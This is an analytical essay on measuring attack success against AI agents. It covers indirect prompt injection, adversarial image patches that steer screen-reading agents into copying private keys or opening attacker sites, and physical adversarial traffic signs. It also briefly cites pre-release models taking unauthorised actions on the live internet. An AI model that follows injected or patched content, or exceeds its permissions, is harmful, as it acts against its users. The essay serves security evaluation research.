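# How static test conditions inflate or deflate measured attack success against AI agents

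## What an attack success rate measures and what a test holds fixed

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Agents read material from strangers and act with their users' permissions, so researchers test how easily a stranger can divert them. Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test runs in which the attacker reached the goal that the test defines.

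Nearly every such test holds something fixed. The web page may be a saved copy, the attack text may come from an old list, and the email server may be a few lines of code that always return the same answer. A static test condition is anything that stays the same from run to run in a test but would vary in use. Such conditions can make the measured ASR higher or lower than it would be for the same agent in use.

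### The agent loop and two ways into it

An agent works in a loop in which it observes, decides, acts and observes again. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting the company's Claude models operate a computer, describes this loop. A developer sends the model a list of tools and a request, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model replies with tool calls, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at given coordinates or typing text. The developer's software carries out the calls on a virtual machine and sends back the results, including an image of the screen. Based on these results, the model either makes more tool calls or finishes with a written answer.

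What an agent observes depends on its design. Some agents read the page's underlying text and structure, some see only a screenshot, and some get both (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, *Atomicity for Agents*, 2026).

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because the model reads everything in a single context. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this context as containing the developer's rules, the user's request and the tools' output, with only textual separators between them. The model can therefore follow a sentence on a web page that reads like an instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker plants instructions in content that the model is likely to retrieve, without ever talking to the model. They demonstrated the attack on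 Bing's chatbot, among other systems. Developers have since trained models to resist it, though Anthropic still warns that text on web pages or in images may override the user's instructions.

An attacker can also target an agent through images, using an adversarial patch, which is an image region optimised to make a vision model give a chosen output. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana, and an image classifier that had been 97% confident of "banana" became 99% confident of "toaster". They had trained the patch on many photographs, at random positions, sizes and angles, so that it would work almost anywhere in a scene. A patch trained in only one position may not work in another. *MIP against Agent* (2025) applied the idea to computer screens, with patches meant to steer an agent when it captures a screenshot.

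### One fraction, many possible values

An attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction, and testers must choose both the numerator and the denominator. In an invented example, an agent sorts email for a small firm. Testers write ten attack emails, each meant to make the agent forward an invoice to an outside address, and try each one five times. In 20 of the 50 tries, the agent writes that it will forward the invoice. It calls the send tool in 12 of those 20, and the invoice arrives in 5 of those 12.

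The testers could count each try as a run, or they could count all five tries of one email as a single run that succeeds if any try does. They might group the tries because a real attacker can send the same email again.

| What counts as success | Each try is a run | Five tries of one email are a run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states that it will forward the invoice | 20/50 = 40% | 8/10 = 80% |
| The agent calls the send tool | 12/50 = 24% | 6/10 = 60% |
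| The invoice arrives | 5/50 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

The agent, the emails and the logs are the same in all six cells. Testers make other choices too, such as whether to count tries in which the agent never opened the attack email. Dropping ten such tries out of 50 would raise the success rate from 10% to 12.5%.

Published attack success rates can vary widely depending on which outcome counts as success. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial patches on web pages in 600 cases across five models. The model produced the attacker's command text in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software recognised the output as the intended action in 47.0%, and the machine was changed as the attacker wanted in 20.3%. One model scored 100% on the first measure and zero on the last. Only the last measures end-to-end success, meaning that the attacker's intended change has happened.

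ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of five attacker goals against an agent. The average ASR was 57% with one attempt at each goal and 80% with 25. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At a uniform 57% per attempt, 25 attempts would make success almost certain. The observed 80% is lower because the goals differed in difficulty, and when one attempt at a hard goal fails, the others tend to fail too.

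By the same formula, a weak attack can look strong if it is tried enough times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They chose 392 because an earlier study of chatbot attacks had compared one method's best-of-392 score (89%) with another's single-try score (31%) and concluded that the first method was more effective.

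Many tests use a second language model to judge whether an attack worked, and its mistakes affect the measured rate. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, their expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. Where the test environment has an outbox, checking it for the email that the attack was meant to send avoids most of this error.

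Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an attack success rate (ASR) depends jointly on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker and the way testers draw their sample. Changing any of the last four can change the ASR even when the model stays the same.

### What a test can freeze

Static conditions enter through the same door. A test of an agent can freeze at least seven things, all of which vary in use:

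- Page content: on a live site, prices, adverts, reviews and search results keep changing.
- Position on the screen: when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, searched twice for "Apple" on the shopping site JD.com, the same product image came up in different places with different neighbours.
- The moment at which the agent reads the page: a live page can load an advert or update a price during the seconds that the agent spends deciding.
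- Tool responses: a real email service may demand a login, reject an attachment or fail to deliver.
- The user's task: people often tell an agent to follow what it finds, such as a setup guide, whereas most benchmarks spell out the whole task in the prompt.
- The attack text: attackers rewrite what fails.
- The model version: providers replace models, and developers change the instructions and filters around them.

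The user's task is an easily overlooked test condition. One fault that *AgentDyn* (2026) identifies in current benchmarks is that the documents an agent reads rarely contain instructions it should follow. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent ignore every instruction it finds in a document. Wang and colleagues found that many defences appear effective on existing benchmarks for this reason, but fail when the agent needs what it reads to do its job.

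Even with all seven conditions held fixed, the agent will not behave exactly the same way each time, because model outputs are partly random. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues note in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) that small early differences can compound until the same agent ends the same task quite differently. An ASR based on one try per case therefore depends on luck as well as on the test conditions.

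The attack text differs from the other six conditions because an opponent controls it. A fixed attack is a text or image that testers use unchanged, whatever the agent or its defence does. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises after seeing how earlier attempts went. The distinction depends on when the revision happens. The patches in *AgentHijack* were optimised at length against each target model, but the testers froze them before the live runs, so they were fixed during those runs. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark with an adaptive attacker, makes the same distinction when it describes earlier security benchmarks for web agents, which prepared their cases before execution and did not use observed outcomes to refine later attacks.

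*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of agents with simulated tools, gives two reasons not to rely on a large set of fixed attacks. Existing injection texts are mostly generic and not tailored to the model under attack, and it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. A partial remedy is to count a case as a success if any attack in a collection works. This imitates an attacker who picks the best text from a list, but not one who writes a new text.

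When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for a model that had resisted the old ones, the ASR rose from 11% to 81%. In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* records at least one success against every model. Unlike an ASR, this result shows only that determined people can find a way in. It gives little indication of how often a given user would encounter a successful attack.

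### From cached pages to live accounts

Test environments can be roughly ranked by how interactive they are. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) grades benchmarks on three levels, from static inputs through partly interactive settings to working sites whose pages change as the agent moves through them. A four-level scale is more useful here.

The least realistic test environment is the cached page, a saved copy that cannot respond as the live site would. Caching, as in the benchmark Mind2Web, lets developers test quickly, but Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *An Illusion of Progress?* that it confines the agent to the path that human annotators recorded. In a rebuilt website, as in WebArena, the agent can explore freely because testers host a working copy of a kind of site, which they reset between runs. Full replicas of modern sites are hard to build, so these tests offer less variety.

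A simulated tool returns prepared or generated output in place of a real program or service. Some are ordinary code that reads and writes a stored inbox or calendar. Others use a language model to generate the tool's replies. This takes little work to set up, but Debenedetti and colleagues object that an injection might also work on the simulating model. The test would then measure the vulnerability of both the agent and the simulator.

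Live execution is at the top, with the agent's actions running on the real platform, using accounts and data that testers set up. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave an agent a real server, a Gmail account, accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted content affected the agent's behaviour and the attacker's goal was achieved. Where a goal left traces, they checked outgoing mail and transaction records. The ASR ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across five models.

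A test's environment and its attacks need separate descriptions, because a realistic environment can be paired with fixed attacks. *LivePI* used real accounts, but its 169 attack cases were prepared in advance. A test with simulated tools can still include an attacker who adapts.

Testers have good reasons to hold conditions fixed. If a page changes between runs, they can't tell whether a new defence or the new page lowered the ASR. Jiang and colleagues wanted to study pages that change while an agent is thinking, but they built a benchmark with scheduled changes because on real sites they could not control when an update arrived and would have no record of the correct outcome. Fixed tests also cost less, since live sites often need people to check the results. And two models can be compared fairly only if they face the same pages, tasks and attacks.

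Live tests can also do harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, cites an Anthropic incident report on pre-release models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models were being evaluated without their cyber safeguards, in an outside environment that was either misconfigured or deliberately connected to the internet. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that live evaluation gives up both safety and comparability, and suggest keeping a stable set of tasks alongside a live one. That seems right, as long as no one treats a result from the stable set as a forecast.

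### Inflation and deflation

A static condition inflates an ASR if it makes the measured rate higher than the rate the same agent would show under stated conditions of use, and deflates it if it makes the measured rate lower. The claim that a benchmark overstates the risk has a definite meaning only if those conditions of use specify which sites the agent visits, what the attacker controls there, how many tries the attacker gets and what outcome counts as harm.

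Liu and colleagues trained each *AgentHijack* patch for one position on the page. In a control experiment, a patch left in that position produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 tries, but it failed in all 96 tries when they moved it to eight nearby positions. The study assumes that the attacker controls one image region at a fixed place on the page. Such an attacker can train the patch for that place, so a test with a fixed position represents the attack reasonably well, apart from differences in browser windows and image compression. But if the attacker is a seller on a shopping site who cannot choose where the product photo will appear, almost all of the measured 11-of-12 success rate is inflation.

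The same frozen page can also prevent an attack from working. Jiang and colleagues study attacks in which the page changes after the agent looks at it but before the agent clicks, so the click lands on something else. On a page that cannot change, this attack has an ASR of zero no matter how many times it is run. That zero is a result of the test environment, and the agent might still be vulnerable on a page that can change.

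Freezing one condition therefore helps a brittle attack and hides another, and an average over both can conceal these errors. Suppose half the attacks in a test are patch attacks and half are timing attacks. On the frozen page, 60% of the patch attacks succeed and none of the timing attacks do. On the live site, the rates are reversed. The overall ASR is 30% in both places, but a developer who relied on the frozen breakdown would defend against patch attacks instead of the timing attacks that work on the live site.

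## Adversarial patches on traffic signs: from research models to commercial cars

Researchers on self-driving cars faced this measurement problem years before anyone built web agents. Many cars use a camera and a vision model to read speed limit and stop signs. From 2017 onwards, some researchers showed that printed patterns could fool such models, while others doubted that the patterns would still work when seen from a moving car. Eventually both sides had tests on commercial cars.

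A hiding attack makes the system miss a sign that is there. An appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't there, for example when the camera captures a poster of a cartoon ghost. This difference matters a great deal outside the laboratory.

### How a patch is made and what undoes it

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each label. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of their target label y. The attacker adjusts the pixels a little and repeats the calculation, looking for the altered image x′ that maximises log P(y | x′) while staying close to the original image x.

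This procedure fits the pattern to one exact set of pixel values, which a camera on the road will almost never record. From far away, the sign covers few pixels, so the pattern's fine detail blurs. An oblique angle squashes the pattern, and sunlight and shade change its brightness. Printers get colours slightly wrong, cameras add noise, and the car's software may rescale the picture before the model receives it. For these reasons, physical attacks typically need much larger changes to the image than digital ones, as Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception*.

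Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, measured the effect of distance. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres. With one of their three attack methods, the detector found none of the altered signs in the digital images. From 0.5 metres it found 29% of the altered prints and 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered prints and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

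The paper's title overstates this result. At 1.5 metres the detector was already missing most of the unaltered prints, so an attack could not lower the detection rate much further. One attack on a separate sign classifier grew stronger with distance, probably because its pattern was coarser. A patch may work best at a particular distance.

In their second 2017 paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested physical stop signs that another group had built and used to fool a classifier. That group had cropped each photograph to the sign and resized the crop before classifying it, which Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued largely removed the effects of scale and viewing angle. The same signs did not fool two standard detectors that had to find them in the whole picture. The cropping step was therefore a static test condition,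 even though the signs and the camera were real.

### Optimising over many random views

The standard remedy is to include the varying conditions in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their method Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of maximising success on one image, the attacker maximises average success over a distribution T of possible views:

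maximise over x′: E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn at random from T

Each t is one way the image might change before it reaches the model, such as a ten-degree rotation combined with dimmer light. The first term rewards patterns that produce the target label across many such changes. The second penalises visible difference d from the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. No one can calculate the average over every possible change, so the algorithm draws a new random sample at each step.

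Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 altered images this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59.

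The simulated rates measure success under conditions the attacker had planned for, because the test transformations came from the same distribution T as the training ones. The photographs are a harder test, since T can only approximate real light, printing and optics. Widening T generally requires a more visible pattern, because the pattern must survive more kinds of change.

Leaving a condition out of T can greatly reduce an attack's success. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) optimised clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from a detector, using simulated people walking through reconstructed street scenes. The full method had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.95%. The ASR fell to 59.83% when the optimisation left out pedestrian motion, 62.09% when it left out the reconstructed scenes, and 71.24% when it left out matched lighting. In physical tests of the full method,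 the detector still found the walking pedestrian in 7.5% of video frames by day and 25.4% at night.

### From a missed frame to a missed stop

All these rates describe a model's output on individual images, but a car acts on a sequence of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector would make a car run them. They printed full-size signs for five published pairings of attack and detector, placed them at the roadside and filmed them along the direction of driving, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They calculated how often the detector found the sign in each distance band and fed these rates into a driving simulator with a full control system, including a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame.

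The attacks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 45% on the detectors, but in the simulator the car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks tended to work at long range and fail at the distances where the car had to decide whether to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was already following the sign when the car had to brake.

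Their distance data also show how a detector-level ASR can mislead. The strongest attack had an ASR of 71.2%, calculated as the share of missed detections averaged over nine distance bands. But that detector could not find even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres, so a clean sign would score about 66% by the same calculation. Most of the apparent success came from the detector's short range, and the attack added about five percentage points.

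The car is still vulnerable to a better-informed attacker. The original attacks were not optimised for realistic sign sizes or the distances that matter for braking. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned them around both, the rate of stop sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

### Published attacks on commercial systems

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial cars. The attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on research models, but only 2 of 30 combinations (6.67%) worked on the commercial systems. The low average reflects outright failure in most combinations and reliable success in two, rather than every car being slightly more resistant than a research model.

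One reason to expect failures is that the attacker cannot inspect a commercial system and has to optimise the patch on another model, and patches often transfer badly between models. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a digital comparison in which an older attack succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was designed for and in 0.5% on another.

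The 2024 study also identifies a design feature that research models lack, which it calls spatial memorization. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it remembers it at that location, even if later frames no longer show it. Research papers usually report the share of frames in which an attack works, but with spatial memorization that share no longer predicts what the driver sees on the dashboard.

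Suppose a car's camera captures a sign in 20 independent frames, and the car stores the sign after recognizing it once. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames must work in all 20, so its chance of success is 0.9^20, or about 12%. An appearing attack that works in only 10% of frames needs to work once, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Successive video frames resemble each other, so real figures would be less extreme. The direction matches the study's finding that hiding attacks are harder, and appearing attacks easier, than research metrics imply. A frame-by-frame test therefore inflates the ASR of hiding attacks and deflates that of appearing attacks.

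The researchers also ran the commercial tests under static conditions, testing each combination three times at 5 mph in sunny weather. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so a single failed combination is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work, although bad luck cannot plausibly explain 28 of them. The low speed matters more because a slow car captures more images of each sign, which should make hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier than at normal road speed.

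### Attacks that did fool production cars

Five years earlier, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues had reported a much higher success rate in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different speed, and optimised them over random changes of perspective, size and brightness. About 40% of the signs they printed and placed around a test track fooled the car's system. These signs worked on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and over several hours of changing daylight.

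The 40% depends heavily on how the researchers chose the signs. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed the screen from various angles and distances. A second classifier, different from the one used to make the signs, then judged the photographs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it read the original sign correctly, and the researchers chose the signs to print from these by hand. Even if they had printed all 100 and 40% had worked, that would be 40 signs, under 3% of the original candidates. The researchers did not test the rest by driving past them, so the true share among all the candidates is unknown.

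Because of this selection, 40% is far too high as an estimate of how often a typical adversarial sign fools a car. It is still a reasonable estimate of what a patient attacker can achieve, because a real attacker would also discard the signs that fail a simple test. The ASR also depends on the definition of success. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if it made the system freeze for about a minute, and as a failure if the system ignored it. An ignored sign would count as a success in a hiding attack.

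More recently, Ma and colleagues reached 97% success with an appearing attack on the systems of two leading car brands. They used an image generator to make pictures that a detector takes for traffic signs but people mostly do not. They drove each car past the picture ten times per scenario, on a sunny afternoon, while a passenger watched the display for a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. Between runs they moved the car away and cleared the system's memory, because a sign stored on the first run could otherwise have counted as a success on the next nine.

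This result fits the 2024 findings better than it first appears. Outdoors at night, their false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames on a research detector, but they calculate that a system with memory would register it every time. In a driving simulator, their picture made the car stop in all ten runs. The older appearing attacks never did, because their patterns became recognisable only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. One detection may therefore be enough to change the dashboard display, but it affects the driving only if it comes early enough for the car to act on it.

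The 97% covers two systems and two types of sign, and it is not evidence that hiding attacks have improved against commercial cars. Much of the newer work on hiding or altering signs still tests only research models. Ji and colleagues, for example, report close to 80% success with printed A4 signs against models whose inner workings they knew.

### What carries over to agents on a screen

Weather, lenses and printers don't affect a software agent's screenshot, and the remaining sources of variation are easier to reproduce. An attacker can install the same browser, set the same window size and save the image in the same format. The attacker can therefore approximate the true distribution of views much more closely than Athalye and colleagues could on the road, so optimisation over random transformations should in principle close more of the gap between test and use.

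It can only do so if the attacker includes the right transformations. Scrolling moves the patch, page zoom and screenshot resizing change its pixels, websites compress uploaded pictures, and adverts or other products appear beside the patch. The *AgentHijack* patches that failed after a small move had much the same weakness as the early stop signs. Compression alone may not protect much. Ma and colleagues applied JPEG compression and other common image filters to their attack. Most of the filters weakened it at high strength, but some attacks still succeeded.

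Patches also transfer poorly to the kind of model that agents use. In the *MotionPatch* tests, a pattern optimised on one conventional detector had an ASR of 79.28% on a newer version of that detector, but an average ASR of only 29.20% on four detectors that combine vision with language. An attacker who can optimise the patch on the agent's own model avoids this loss. This is one reason to check what access to the model a patch study gives the attacker before applying its ASR to a commercial agent.

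The effect of memory depends on the attacker's goal. If a single wrong click sends a payment, the attack resembles an appearing attack, and every new screenshot gives it another chance to work. If the attacker needs the agent to overlook a warning throughout a ten-step task, the attack resembles a hiding attack and must succeed at every step. A test that gives the agent one screenshot and records one answer would understate the first risk and overstate the second.

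Selecting images that work is also easier against software. Morgulis and colleagues needed the television because the car's sign reader worked only while the car was moving, and they could not drive past 1,500 signs. Someone attacking a commercial agent can run it on 1,500 images and keep the ones that succeed. An average like the 6.67% on commercial cars would be a poor estimate of that attacker's chances.

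## Adversarial patches on web pages whose layout changes

Patches on a computer screen face fewer disturbances than patches on road signs, but a web page's layout can change every time it loads. *MIP against Agent* reports that patches succeeded in 75% to 100% of runs on new screens that differed only slightly from the training screens. Another group tested the same method on pages where the image moved and the content around it changed, and it succeeded in 6% to 11% of runs. The changing layout explains some of that gap, but the two tests also used different models, sites and attack goals.

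### A patch that stays in one place

The MIP researchers worked in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment where agents operate a Windows computer. The agent first runs a screen parser, a program that finds the buttons, icons and text in a screenshot, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them in words. A vision-language model from Meta's Llama 3.2 family then receives the marked screenshot, the list and the user's request, and writes a short program that the agent's software runs.

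The patch covered about one-seventh of the screenshot and sat either in the centre of the desktop wallpaper or in the first post of a feed on the social network Bluesky. The attacker wanted the model to write one of two prepared programs, one that fills the computer's memory and one that opens an explicit website. A run counted as a success only if the model's output matched the prepared program exactly.

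The researchers trained each patch on a single screenshot and a single user request, and it worked every time on that pair. When they changed only the request, the patch worked in 57% to 100% of runs if the model always chose its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and in 31% to 66% if the model drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. When they changed only the screenshot, the patch never worked.

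That last comparison isolates the effect of a frozen screen well, because the patch, the model and the request stayed the same. The screens changed only slightly. On the desktop, the icons moved while the patch stayed in the centre with its pixels intact. But moving the icons altered the rest of the picture and the parser's list, which mattered because the optimisation had fitted the patch to one exact combination of picture and text.

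Exact matching may exaggerate the collapse, because a patch can keep much of its influence over the model and still score close to zero. The prepared programs were 33 and 52 tokens long, and one wrong token made the run a failure. If the patch gives the model a 98% chance of getting each token right, provided the earlier ones were right, the model produces the shorter program correctly 51% of the time (0.98^33) and the longer one 35% of the time (0.98^52). At 90% per token, the rates are 3% and 0.4%.

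The researchers then trained patches on 12 screenshots and 12 requests at once, much as the road sign researchers optimised over random transformations. On 12 new screenshots with 12 new requests, these patches worked in every run when the model always output the most likely next token, and in 75% to 90% of runs with random sampling.

The "new screenshots" differ less from the originals than the term suggests. The new desktops had icons in different places and the new feeds had different posts below the patch, but the patch itself never moved. A fixed position is realistic for a wallpaper, although an open window may cover the patch. For a social media feed, it assumes that the attacker's post comes first, which the platform controls. The 144 combinations of 12 screenshots and 12 requests include only 12 new layouts.

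Other parts of the agent also affected the result. With a different screen parser, the same patches worked on new screens and requests in 40% to 98% of runs, even with the most predictable sampling. In another test, the researchers started the agent on an empty desktop and asked it to summarise the latest posts on the social network. It took one to ten actions to get there, and its record of those actions became part of the model's input. The patches then worked on new screens in 38% to 67% of runs. A test that shows the agent the patch on its first step would not measure this drop in success.

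### Letting the image move

Zhang and colleagues, who made the two searches for "Apple" on JD.com, assumed in their test that the attacker is an ordinary user of a website, such as a seller. This attacker can upload an image but can't choose where it appears or what appears beside it. The researchers named their own attack Chameleon.

The experiment simulated six websites: Amazon and Taobao for shopping, RedNote and Bilibili for social media, and NetEase Cloud Music and QQ Music for streaming. For each site, a language model helped turn the live page into an empty template with the real layout and styling. The content came from a collection of real items, such as product photos with their titles and prices, averaging more than 5,000 per site. A program filled the template with randomly chosen items and the attacker's image, then took a screenshot. A second language model wrote a plausible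 user request for each screenshot. The test set had 1,200 screenshots per site, with different surrounding images and requests from those used in training.

The attacker tried to make the model output a command to open a particular web address, and the output again had to match exactly. Zhang and colleagues compared Chameleon with two older methods. One optimised the image without a web page around it. The other followed MIP and used 12 handmade screenshots per image. The table gives the average ASR over the six sites.

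| Model | Image optimised without a page | MIP method, 12 screenshots | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the older methods' success rates as close to zero, which is fair when comparing methods but understates the risk. If a thousand agents running one of these models each loaded a page with a patch, even the weakest patch in the table would hijack about 39 of them.

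The averages also obscure large differences between sites. Chameleon's ASR ranged from 8.1% for UI-TARS on QQ Music to 76.6% for LLaVA on NetEase Cloud Music. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can choose the site.

Chameleon introduces training on a large supply of generated pages and a reward for patches that draw the model's attention to the image. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the generated pages with 100 screenshots they had collected by hand, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 16.7% on OS-Atlas and from 50.1% to 34.0% on LLaVA. When they kept the generated pages but dropped the attention reward, it fell only to 28.0% on OS-Atlas and 42.6% on LLaVA.

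The version without the attention reward is also the best to compare with MIP, since both train only on the model's output and differ mainly in the variety of pages. On OS-Atlas, the ASR was 6.8% with 12 handmade screenshots and 28.0% with generated pages; on LLaVA, it was 11.1% and 42.6%. Most of Chameleon's advantage therefore seems to come from training on many different pages.

Using a variety of pages did not help the patches work on unrelated models. OS-Atlas and UI-TARS are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL, and patches transferred between these related models to some extent. In one test, patches made for OS-Atlas worked on Qwen2-VL in 19.2% of cases, and patches made for Qwen2-VL worked on OS-Atlas in 14.1%. LLaVA has a different architecture and different training data, and every pairing with it had an ASR of 0.00%. Transfer also failed between more closely related models in the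 MIP study, where a patch trained on three Llama models together never worked on a fourth.

These zeros apply to attacks that must force an exact command, which is harder than changing what a model thinks it sees. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only public image encoders and misled closed commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A dishonest seller might need only a product photo that the agent mistakes for something better. The paper did not test agents on changing pages, so its rates, like Chameleon's zeros, don't show how often such attacks would succeed there.

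### Were the earlier success rates too high?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of earlier attacks "has been overestimated". The direct way to check this would be to run the same patches on both a fixed page and changing pages, but their main experiment used only changing pages. They contrast their results with high success rates from earlier papers, but those rates were measured on other agents under other conditions.

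The original MIP experiments differed from Zhang and colleagues' test in much more than layout. The MIP researchers attacked Llama models and used a patch that filled one-seventh of the screen, far more than a typical product thumbnail. They needed 20,000 to 28,000 optimisation steps to make patches that worked on new screens, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 5,000. Undertraining may therefore explain part of MIP's low success rate in the later test.

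Attack success also depends on the size of the image. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) pasted altered images into simulated screenshots. The attack worked in 29% of cases when a 128-pixel image appeared in a 2,048-pixel screenshot, and in 55% when a 256-pixel image appeared in a 512-pixel one. When other text on the page described the original image, the rates fell to 13% and 38%.

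The other older method also comes from that study. Wu and colleagues reported success rates of up to 67% on rebuilt shopping, classified advertising and forum sites. The agents in that result used a captioner, a separate model that describes each image in words for the main model. The attack targeted the captioner, which reads the image file separately from the page, so the image's position on the page made no difference. Against an agent that saw only the screenshot, a different attack that did not need the model's weights worked in 10% of cases. The agents in the Chameleon test had no captioner, so the drop from 67% to about 5% is very weak evidence about the effect of changing layouts.

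The Chameleon figures are also imperfect estimates of risk on real websites. The test pages came from the same generator and templates as the training pages, which favored Chameleon. If a site redesigned its product cards or showed different versions to different users, the patch would appear on pages outside the range it was trained on. Exact matching, by contrast, lowers the measured success rates. An extra space or a "www" in the address counted as a failure even if the agent would have opened the attacker's site anyway, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably call their rates a lower bound.

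They also ran one complete demonstration, in which a UI-TARS agent controlled a browser and had to open the first recommended playlist on NetEase Cloud Music. The agent did so when the page showed the original image, but went straight to the attacker's promotional site when the page showed the altered one. This shows that the output can become a real browser action. But the demonstration covered a single task on a static copy of the site, with the same layout and item order in both conditions, so it did not test a changing page.

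The claim that a fixed layout inflates attack success rate (ASR) is still correct. The best evidence is in the MIP study, where the ASR of patches trained on one screen fell from 100% to zero when the screen changed. The Chameleon experiment doesn't show how much a fixed layout inflates ASR for other patches.

### From the attacker's text to a changed computer

In *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the layout fixed and tracked what happened after the patch had influenced the model. They ran every combination of 15 attack goals, two web pages and four user tasks once on each of five models, for 600 cases in all. The goals included copying a private key, changing a settings file and stopping a service.

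The paper describes these as online tests in real environments. The agents operated a working computer, but the pages were local copies of a GitHub project page and a Chinese programming blog. The copies had no adverts, logins, recommendations or content updates, and each patch stayed in the position it was trained for.

In the placement control, the patch worked in 11 of 12 tries at one position and in none of the 96 tries at the eight points around it. If those tries were independent, the true success rate at the surrounding points is unlikely to be above about 3%. Random patches and harmless pieces of web pages did not trigger the attack either, so the effect depended on both the optimised pattern and its exact position.

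One likely reason is that vision models cut the screenshot into a grid of small squares and turn the squares into tokens. If the patch moves by part of a square, every square it covers contains a different slice of the pattern.

The placement control counted only the attacker's text. The table shows the main experiment's three success rates for each model. A valid action is one that the agent's software accepted as the intended action. WASP, a benchmark in the next section, similarly distinguishes partial from completed attacks.

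| Model | Attacker's text | Valid action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

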